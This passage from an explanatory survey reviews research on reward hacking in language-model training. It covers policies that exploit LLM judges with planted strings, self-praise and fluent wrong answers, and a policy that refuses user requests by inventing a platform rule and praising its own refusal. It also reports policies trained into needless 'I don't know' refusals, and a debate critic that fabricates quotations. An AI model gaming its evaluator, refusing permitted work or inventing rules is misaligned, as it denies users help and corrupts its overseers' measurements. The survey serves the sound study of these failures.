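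A gold score can therefore rise while the answers get worse, or fall for reasons people wouldn't care about. Nobody knows how closely the measured peaks match the points where people would have noticed a decline.

Gao and colleagues note that their method can't measure a further gap, between the labels people give and what they actually want. Using the 70-billion-parameter gold model doesn't measure it either. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even if a reward model reproduced the raters' judgments perfectly, the policy would still learn to fake the grasp. A real product would have this problem in addition to the one in the experiments.

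This makes the formulas a poor guide to when a particular product will start to deteriorate. It weakens the argument about fixed errors much less, because that argument requires only a scoring function that departs from some standard. The gold model provides that standard exactly, whether or not its judgments are good.

### Training without a separate reward model

A developer might hope to avoid the whole problem by having no reward model. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods, the policy learns directly from people's comparisons. The method starts from the tilting formula, in which an answer's new probability depends on its old probability and its reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

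reward = β ln(new probability ÷ old probability) + a constant for each prompt

DPO treats this quantity as the answer's score and adjusts the policy until the scores predict which answers people preferred. It uses no separate evaluator, so the question of who aligned the evaluator doesn't arise.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to a human-written one. As they allowed more KL divergence, quality rose and then fell. When they allowed a lot, quality typically peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

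The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Contrary to the usual worry, the largest policy was less prone to overoptimization than the smallest, which began to overoptimize almost at once. Under one of the three methods, the largest policy showed little or no decline.

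Rafailov and colleagues also measured how accurately each policy's built-in scores predicted people's preferences. Among policies of the same size, those with more accurate scores didn't tend to write better summaries.

The cause may differ slightly from the one with a separate reward model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them, sometimes wrongly. In DPO, no new answers are scored. The comparisons used for training cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers and leave the policy's behaviour on the rest largely open. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. One person prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with anything. A policy that gives the first two answers half the time each fits this data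 as well as any policy can, but so does a policy that always gives the third.

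## What happens when a language-model judge is the reward

Unlike the reward models in those experiments, a language-model judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so its errors might be rarer or harder to exploit. In October and November 2026, three studies trained policies directly on such judges' verdicts. The judges had frozen weights and were told only to decide whether an answer was correct. Their prompts didn't mention training or any other result of the verdict, so the judges had almost no outcome to pursue.

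### Which flaw a policy finds first

Even on the easy task of comparing a maths answer with a reference answer, some language-model judges accept a lone "{" as correct, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A policy that learns this can collect rewards without doing any maths.

A list of such flaws doesn't show which ones matter in training. Huang and colleagues had found that one small judge accepted many of these strings but no policy exploited it, while a policy did exploit a more accurate judge made from the first by further training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. GRPO can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

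exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Each of their training steps used 256 answers, so multiplying the exposure by 256 gives the average number of rewards a pattern receives per step at the start of training.

In one run, the policy began 2.13 percent of its answers with a claim that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim on 61 percent of problems. At 256 answers per step, that gives 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewards per step. A second pattern, a bare assertion that the answer was correct and provable, fooled the judge 90 percent of the time, but it appeared in only 0.59 percent of answers, so it earned about 1.4 rewards per step. From step 60, the policy exploited the first pattern, which earned more rewards per step, even though the judge had a higher false positive rate on the second.

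#### Planting the flaws

Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers from the policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, fit any of the 14 patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step for them. The team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the 14 patterns.

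Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. The team rotated these doses across three starting policies, so that every pattern appeared once at each dose and its dose didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judges. Together the planted strings replaced about a quarter of the examples.

The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. Three runs were controls without planted patterns, and none of these led to exploitation. The team counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that used it and were wrong but accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

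This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is a pattern's false positive rate multiplied by its starting frequency. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

False positive rates still helped predict which patterns would be exploited. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher false positive rate than an unexploited one in about 94 percent of comparisons, against 97 percent for exposure. Most of the 14 patterns rarely fool a given judge, and the false positive rate is enough to rule those out. Exposure helps more in choosing between the patterns that remain. The judge's overall accuracy did not help. The exploited pattern belonged to the less accurate judge in only 38 percent of comparisons,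 below the 50 percent expected by chance, but four judges are too few to show that higher accuracy makes exploitation more likely.

The two judges in the earlier puzzle fit this account. The more accurate one was right about 98 percent of the time on a balanced set of the policy's answers, but it accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems. The other judge, the model it came from, was right 93 percent of the time and accepted "{" on 13 percent. Training from the same three policies exploited the more accurate judge every time and the other judge once.

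The 33 runs with planted patterns shared three starting policies, so the team ran six more with new starting policies. Each new run had only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples and were chosen so that exposure gave a different prediction from one of the two separate rates. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first, and exploitation began within the range of steps the team had recorded in advance.

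#### Blocking one pattern

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues rejected one pattern by rule, as a developer might after discovering a flaw, but every policy still exploited something. They had recorded their predictions before training. In two runs, blocking the pattern with the highest false positive rate made no difference because the policy was already moving toward a different one. In the other two, blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

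Exposure predicted three of the four winners, and false positive rates predicted none. In the run where exposure failed to predict the winner, the judge accepted 30 percent of answers with the predicted pattern and 26 percent of the policy's answers overall. GRPO rewards only answers that score above average, so producing the pattern gave the policy little advantage.

In the analysis by Shang and colleagues, the push toward an answer is its probability times its advantage. Exposure is a simpler version of that push, and a developer can measure it before training. When the team replaced the false positive rate with a pattern's expected advantage, the resulting score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

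The push explains only which pattern wins first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern, which had started with lower exposure but fooled the judge more often, later replaced the first. Once most answers used the first pattern, the average reward was close to what that pattern earned, so only something the judge accepted more often could still become more common. As in the tilting formula, strong enough optimization favours the highest-scoring answer, provided the policy still produces it.

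#### Hard questions

Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, which the original policy answered correctly about 17 percent of the time. Some patterns in the easy questions, which it answered correctly 76 percent of the time, had much higher exposure but were not exploited.

GRPO's grouping explains much of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard questions and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted "{" on a hard question was therefore often the only success in its group of eight, or one of two. The judges were about as easy to fool on both sets, but the average advantage of an accepted answer was 2.6 times as large on the hard questions. Difficulty may not be the whole cause, because the two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, and the team did not train on sets from a single source.

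This result is awkward for developers because a policy has the most to learn from hard questions, and those are also the questions on which an honest answer is least likely to outscore a false one.

These experiments show that planted flaws can come to dominate what a policy learns, but they don't measure how often flaws arise naturally. They used one small policy and one kind of maths problem. Some judges resisted the attacks. xVerify, a small model built to check answers, accepted each planted string on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and no policy exploited it. A newer general model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted almost none of the strings, so the team didn't train a policy against it.

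### Habits that accompany good answers

A lone bracket is a useless answer, but many of the features that judges overrate also appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this overlap makes the features easier to exploit in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A rubric is the list of written criteria that a judge applies.

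The researchers gave the evaluator an error of known size by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, for eight combinations of feature and task. They used the score without the bonus as the standard.

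The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The other two were blessings in the instruction task and the fixed format in the health task. The researchers suspect these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time, which fits the exposure account.

In the six cases, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin earlier for features that were at least as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. Blessings in health answers were about equally common in both, and exploitation began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at steps 460 and 478 on the two tasks. A likely reason is that when good answers often contain a certain phrase, training on them makes the phrase more common before the judge's bias toward it has had much effect. Measuring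 exposure on the starting policy would miss that growth.

Six cases are too few to establish a precise relationship, and a correlation with success doesn't prove what caused the success. But this kind of error may be hard to notice early, because the feature and real quality would rise together.

Exploiting the judge made the policy worse at its tasks. On a test of instruction following, it scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On the health test, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that another language model grades, the policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction task scored slightly higher than the untrained one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader had some of the same biases that training had exploited.

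### Wrong answers that look right

Ordinary mistakes are much harder to block than "{", which a developer could block with a line of code. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained policies on school maths problems with judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. He did not plant any flaws for the policies to exploit. The reward was the judge's confidence that the final answer was correct, rescaled to make different judges comparable.

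The table gives results for some of the pairs, averaged over runs and measured on 200 problems that weren't in the training data. In the last two rows, the policy trained on correct labels instead of a judge.

| Judge | Policy | Correct answers, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
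| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct labels | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – |
| Correct labels | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – |

By the end of training, the weakest Qwen judge approved practically every answer the small policy gave, though fewer than one in ten was correct. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge did much better, but at a fixed threshold it accepted 16 percent of the small policy's wrong answers at the start of training and 47 percent late in training.

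The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with a normal-looking mistake. In one, three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82. In a reading of 220 accepted answers that had been marked wrong, 127 had set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 had misread a quantity. A few of the rest turned out to be correct. The accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than the rejected ones, so length doesn't explain why the judge accepted them.

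The policy makes errors like these all the time without anyone planting them. With the weakest Qwen judge, about 78 percent of the small policy's training answers were wrong at first, and the judge accepted 45 percent of the wrong ones and 80 percent of the right ones at the study's threshold. Out of 64 answers in a step, it would accept roughly 22 wrong answers and 11 right ones. Training used the judge's graded confidence, not this threshold, so the count is only a rough guide. But it suggests that most of the answers that looked successful were wrong even at the start.

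With a judge as the reward, the average accuracy of each policy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. This differs from the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where quality first rose and then fell.

#### What the correct labels show

Training with correct labels improved the 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The policy's accuracy therefore stayed flat under a judge because of the judge, and not because the training recipe was too short or too weak.

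The smaller policy gained 2.2 points with correct labels, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so the recipe might not have improved it even with a perfect evaluator. That would explain why its accuracy stayed flat under the best judge, but not why it fell to 9 percent under the worst.

Accuracy on the training problems could also mislead a developer. It rose early in 11 of the 12 judge-policy pairs, in one from 24 to 39 percent. In the four cases that Haosen Wang checked, the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its random samples came closer to the answer that was already its most likely one, and that answer was correct about as often as before.

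#### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

Two comparisons chosen in advance suggest that a judge isn't safe just because it is much stronger than the policy. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against a judge about six times its size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a judge about five times its size. The first pair had the larger gap in both size and measured skill, but its policy fooled the judge to the same degree 3.5 times sooner, at about step 26 instead of step 90.

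Across the 12 pairs, judges that were better at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30. But the study couldn't establish that the judge's own ability mattered more than the gap, because it had too few pairs, many of them shared a judge or a policy, and each had only two to four runs. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The results therefore provide little evidence about a judge that is clearly weaker than the policy it grades.

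Size was also a poor predictor of how hard a judge was to fool when comparing across families. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed greatly. As the table shows, the OLMo judge accepted 94 percent of the small policy's answers at the end, and the Qwen judge accepted 58 percent.

### When the criteria leave something out

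A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer, even though checking one specific point at a time should make its task easier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's when they compared the same answers without it.

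The policy improved mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. A rubric for medical advice might give a point for listing side effects but have no criterion against inventing them. A better judge wouldn't fix that, because it would still give the point for the list.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each answer with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, then counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This count can reveal careless grading but not, at least directly, a missing criterion, since both judges use the same list.

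### Judges that reason first

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring resists exploitation. The paper treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as the gold standard and used them to train smaller Qwen judges. Some of these judges scored answers immediately, while others reasoned first. Each judge's scores then served as the reward for training policies on general user requests.

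The policies trained against judges that scored immediately all reached almost the highest possible score from those judges, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall and raised the peak before it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent the fall either.

With the reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores kept rising, but the researchers found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had stopped helping users. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it claimed that a platform policy forbade writing essays, inserted text marking the end of its response, and added an assessment praising the refusal. It then made up a detailed rule banning what the user had asked for. The policy used this strategy in more than 100 examples that the researchers inspected.

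The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about this pattern, but it still gave high scores. The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy beat the baseline model about 90 percent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

Selection for high scores could have produced this strategy without any intent to deceive, even though it looks like deliberate deception. Gold scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, as one would expect if the policy had happened to produce a few successful tricks that training then amplified and combined. Nobody had planted these tricks, so the failures that Lyu and colleagues produced by planting strings can also occur without planting.

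A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict how policies trained against it would turn out. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, or 89.7 with rubrics. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet its policies got much higher gold scores. A second 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored almost the same, 85.1, but its policies failed in the same way as those of the judges without reasoning.

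The first reasoning judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, which the second had never seen. The first may therefore have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its strengths, so that any trick that fooled one also fooled the other. This is a guess, but it fits the results. If so, a high score from the gold judge was no evidence of quality here, because the gold judge made the same mistake as the first judge.

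### Errors that no policy exploits

All these policies received rewards for answers that didn't deserve them. Yue and Vance found that a judge can also do harm by rejecting good answers. In 814 runs, they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

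At their normal settings, most of the judges accepted so many answers that the policies learned to answer almost everything. The researchers made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35 percent of the untrained model's answers. One judge then had to be more than 98 percent confident to accept an answer, so it rejected the claim that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, to which it gave a probability of 96 percent.

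The Llama model correctly named the capital of a former state on 12 of the 750 training questions, but the judge rejected 11 of these answers. Correct answers to those questions therefore earned an average reward of 0.08, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. After training, the model refused to answer 98 percent of new questions about former capitals it had previously known, such as Constantinople and Saigon. It refused only about 1 percent of questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

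The model hadn't forgotten the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94 percent of the refused questions correctly.

By rejecting correct answers, the judge ranked a refusal, "I don't know", above them. The second premise of the fixed-error argument requires nothing more. This involved no exploit, since "I don't know" is a legitimate answer and earned exactly the credit the developers had assigned to it. Measuring exposure would not have revealed the problem in advance, because exposure counts only wrong acceptances.

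#### Twelve verdicts

A very strict evaluator makes a model refuse more questions, regardless of which answers the evaluator rejects. When the researchers rejected correct answers at random until the Llama model abstained as often as it did with a judge, it refused about half of the questions about former capitals it knew, and the Qwen model refused about a fifth. Any additional refusals with the judges had to result from which answers they rejected.

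To test this directly, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on the twelve former capitals. When the list rejected none of them, Llama refused 31 percent of the former capitals in new questions. When it rejected four, Llama refused 85 percent, and when it rejected all twelve, 97 percent. With a more lenient list, which accepted as many answers as a real answer key would, changing the same twelve verdicts raised refusals from 5 percent to 90 percent. The list's effect was as large as the judge's, even though a list of verdicts has no goals.

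The policy also became stricter than the judge it was trained against, turning what had been a matter of degree into something close to a rule. With the four strictest judges, Llama refused between 62 and 95 percent of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

Using several judges didn't help. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, led Llama to refuse 95 percent of the time and Qwen 85 percent. The judges came from different labs but doubted the same answers. On one dataset, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time.

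#### What a policy takes from its judge

Other errors did not spread in this way. If a judge wrongly accepted one particular answer, the policy often memorized it for that question, but by one measure only about 9 percent of the effect carried over to new questions. An error that follows a visible pattern carries over much more. When a grader gave credit to long wrong answers, about two thirds of the effect on training questions also appeared on new ones. When it rejected most correct answers to certain types of question, about 80 to 90 percent of the effect did.

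The same limit applies to a judge's knowledge, which developers had hoped the policy would learn. On new questions, policies trained with an answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than policies trained without outside knowledge. A policy learns little about one trivia question from a verdict on another, though it can easily learn to doubt a whole category.

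The researchers graded the policies without outside knowledge against the model's own earlier answers. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the model before training and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 agreed. On average, policies trained this way scored almost exactly as well as those trained with an answer key, and they refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals. This method avoided the judges' errors but could reward the model's own mistakes. It worked worse for Qwen on one dataset, where the model often gave the same wrong answer with confidence.

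These results come from short factual questions, and the researchers wrote the test on capitals themselves after noticing the problem in the training data. Judges did have a similar effect in a second category, questions about which country a place is in. In a trial with open-ended requests, the judges' wrong rejections didn't cluster by category, so the researchers couldn't test whether the effect occurs there too.

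### What average accuracy leaves out

Exposure and average accuracy use the same information. The sum of exposure over every pattern of wrong answer is the share of the policy's answers that the judge wrongly accepts. The average doesn't show how that share is distributed across those patterns.

The boastful pattern in the first example had an exposure of 1.3 percent, or about 3.3 rewards per step. If 100 unrelated patterns shared the same 1.3 percent equally, each would earn about 0.03 rewards per step. In the 36 main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step took over within 300 steps. A policy would probably exploit the judge that rewards the boastful pattern but not the one that rewards the 100 unrelated patterns, even though both judges would be equally accurate.

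The numbers are just as small for wrong rejections. Twelve answers are 1.6 percent of 750 training questions, so changing the verdicts on them barely affects a judge's accuracy. But if all twelve concern one category, a policy can learn to stop answering questions in it, whereas scattered rejections give it no rule to learn. The policy's own averages may not show the damage either. Yue and Vance found that policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, against 26.6 with equally strict random rejections. Although the totals were nearly the same, the judges had concentrated the refusals in particular categories.

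A judge's accuracy also doesn't measure how much reward the policy could get by doing something else, so the same verdicts can do more harm in one setting than in another. Wrongly accepting an answer does more harm on a hard question, where few honest answers succeed, than on an easy one. Wrongly rejecting one does more harm when a refusal gets partial credit than when it gets none.

A developer could measure much of this before training by sampling the policy's answers and breaking down the judge's errors by type of answer and question. But that requires a reliable way to spot the errors. A simple program can spot them in maths problems with known answers. For open-ended writing, the check is usually another model, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave high marks to a policy that had learned to refuse its users' requests.

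## How exploitation can be limited, and what each method assumes

Developers can limit exploitation by reducing the optimization pressure on the evaluator's errors, adding new correct labels to fix those errors, or replacing the evaluator's judgment with a check. Each method needs something the evaluator can't supply.

| Method | How it limits exploitation | What it needs from outside the evaluator |
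|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or a KL penalty | Reduces pressure | A sign that true quality has peaked |
| Ensembles and pessimistic scoring | Reduces pressure | Other evaluators with different errors |
| Debate | Reduces pressure | A critic that can expose real flaws |
| Retraining on new answers | Adds correct labels | Labels for the current policy's answers |
| Adversarial training | Adds correct labels | Labels, and a search that finds the right errors |
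| Answer keys, tests and proof checkers | Replaces judgment | A complete and correct specification |

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the gold score falls. A KL penalty has much the same effect. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, as stopping earlier would have done, but didn't change the gold score at any given distance from that point. It did raise the proxy score at each distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be very sensitive to the training settings.

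A small error in locating the peak reduces gold reward only a little. With the earlier invented values for reinforcement learning, α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, gold reward peaks at about 20 nats. If β is really 0.30, the peak is at about 7 nats, with a gain of 0.82, and a developer who trains to 20 nats still gets 0.67. The policy becomes worse than when it started only beyond about 55 nats. But estimating α and β takes gold scores, and the rule from Aouad and colleagues that ties the KL budget to the amount of preference data is only a rough substitute for those estimates.

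Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, compared several stopping rules on 200 simulated training runs, most of them using reward models. Some runs got worse after a peak, while others kept improving. The best rule stopped a run after its score on a separate evaluation fell twice in a row. It caught 99 percent of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of the improving ones. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38 percent of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 25 percent of the improving ones, because the loss levels off in both kinds of run.

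These results depend on the separate evaluation measuring true quality with only some random noise, as it did in the simulation. A developer most needs to know whether a real evaluation does the same. A real benchmark may share the training judge's errors, as Arena-Hard apparently did when it gave a slightly higher score to a policy that had learned to praise itself. The best rule in the simulation would have let that policy continue.

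In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues for evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimized. In one of his examples, an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's job was to identify defects, and its precision at this didn't change, but a developer who saw only the pass rate would have had no reason to stop optimizing.

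Other methods look for exploitation more directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a hacking detector to decide when to stop training. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies better than ones trained with a KL penalty, so the comparison assumes that GPT-4 doesn't share the reward model's errors. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict before training when exploitation will begin, using records from 325 training runs on coding problems. Using these predictions to choose and order the training problems delayed exploitation by 96.6 percent and improved performance, while putting easy problems before hard ones made exploitation worse. Building such a predictor requires many earlier runs in which someone could already recognize exploitation.

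A developer can also weaken best-of-n by choosing among the answers at random, with better odds for those that score higher. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the right amount of randomness kept gold reward near its peak even as the number of answers grew. But in some cases gold reward fell as soon as selection began, so there was no gain to preserve. Stopping early likewise helps only if there is a gain to protect, and training on the verdicts of Haosen Wang's weakest judges barely improved accuracy before it fell.

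### Combining several evaluators

If evaluators make different mistakes, a developer can combine their scores so that no single mistake raises the combined score much. Suppose three reward models give a bad answer 9, 3 and 3. The average is 5, and a pessimistic rule that takes the lowest score gives 3. Another pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty when the scores disagree. But if all three models give the answer a 9, all three rules give it a 9 too.

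In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real preference data to compare ensembles of reward models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles that didn't. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the outputs of optimized policies, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. In one best-of-n test on summaries of Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3 percent of the time on average. An ensemble that shared one pretraining run reached 87.3 percent, and one with five different pretraining runs reached 90 percent. Pessimistic rules for combining the models' scores generally did about as well as a plain average.

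The ensembles still failed when their members all made the same mistake. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, though only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was instead for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer facts to get wrong. The preference data contained few outputs this extreme, and all the reward models had extrapolated in the same direction.

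Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe how agreement limits the benefit of averaging. If J evaluators have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If each evaluator's error has variance σ², averaging five evaluators cuts the variance to 0.2σ² when their errors are uncorrelated. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five cuts it only to 0.6σ², and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In one panel of four real evaluators, averaging helped about as much as it would have with 1.5 independent ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble approaches the best possible result if its members are unbiased, but not if they share mistakes.

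A developer can't find the shared errors by studying the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 3 and all five judges overrated it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish them.

In a test on 120 school maths problems, an ensemble of evaluators usually failed to pick a correct answer even when one was available. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one was correct for about 37 percent of the problems. Choosing answers by the average score of five evaluators gave a correct one for only 10 percent. The ensemble did better than single evaluators by about three percentage points, and no pessimistic rule for combining the scores reliably beat the plain average.

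An ensemble can fail under longer training in much the same way as a single evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the policy's accuracy on maths problems rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Taking the majority verdict of five judges, as Yue and Vance did, also failed to remove the judges' shared doubt about former capitals. Pessimistic scoring could make that kind of error worse, because a single judge's doubt could lower a correct answer's score.

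### Debate

An ensemble adds more opinions about an answer. Debate instead adds an argument against it, which the judge reads before deciding.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Gemini model to play two roles. As "Alice", it solved a competition-style maths problem, and as "Bob", it wrote a short critique of the solution. A weaker Gemini model with frozen weights then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. For example, if six votes favoured Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers to measure the results but not to train either role.

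Without Bob, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained such comments. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The stability is probably more valuable than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, since a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop the run without Bob.

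Debate works if real flaws are easier to argue convincingly than invented ones, and the experiments only partly support this. In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge overrated length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think that without such limits, debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default.

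When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side it favoured, and Bob improved only slowly.

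Some simpler changes didn't help. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it was given only one. Critics with frozen weights did no better than no critic, which suggests that the critic has to keep learning as the policy changes.

Debate is the hardest method to place in the table's grouping because it makes the judge's errors less rewarding but can also make the verdicts more accurate. It improves accuracy without new labels by using the policy's own ability to find mistakes. This helps when the policy knows more than the judge, but it won't expose an error that both make. Debate may also work less well for essays or advice, where a critic often has no definite mistake to point to.

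### Retraining on the policy's new answers

A reward model learns from an early policy's answers, then has to score a later policy's answers, which are quite different. Developers can correct for this by collecting new comparisons on the later answers and retraining the reward model before they continue optimizing the policy.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose that k rounds of training cover a total distance d, so that each round covers d/k. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, it adds (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)). Summing over the k rounds gives

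gold reward = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The first term is the gain from a single round, so retraining adds βd ln k. With α = 0.6, β = 0.24 and d = 4.5, a single round gives a gain of 1.08. Using four rounds adds 0.24 × 4.5 × ln 4, or about 1.50, for a total of 2.57. Later rounds add less. The second adds 0.75 and the fourth adds 0.31.

This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model is as good on the new answers as the first was on the old ones. It also assumes that distance adds up, so that four rounds of 1.125 take the policy a distance of 4.5 from where it started. Gao and colleagues say the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. Otherwise, a developer could get an unlimited gain by dividing the same distance into ever smaller steps. The formula is least reliable over very short distances, which many small rounds would use.

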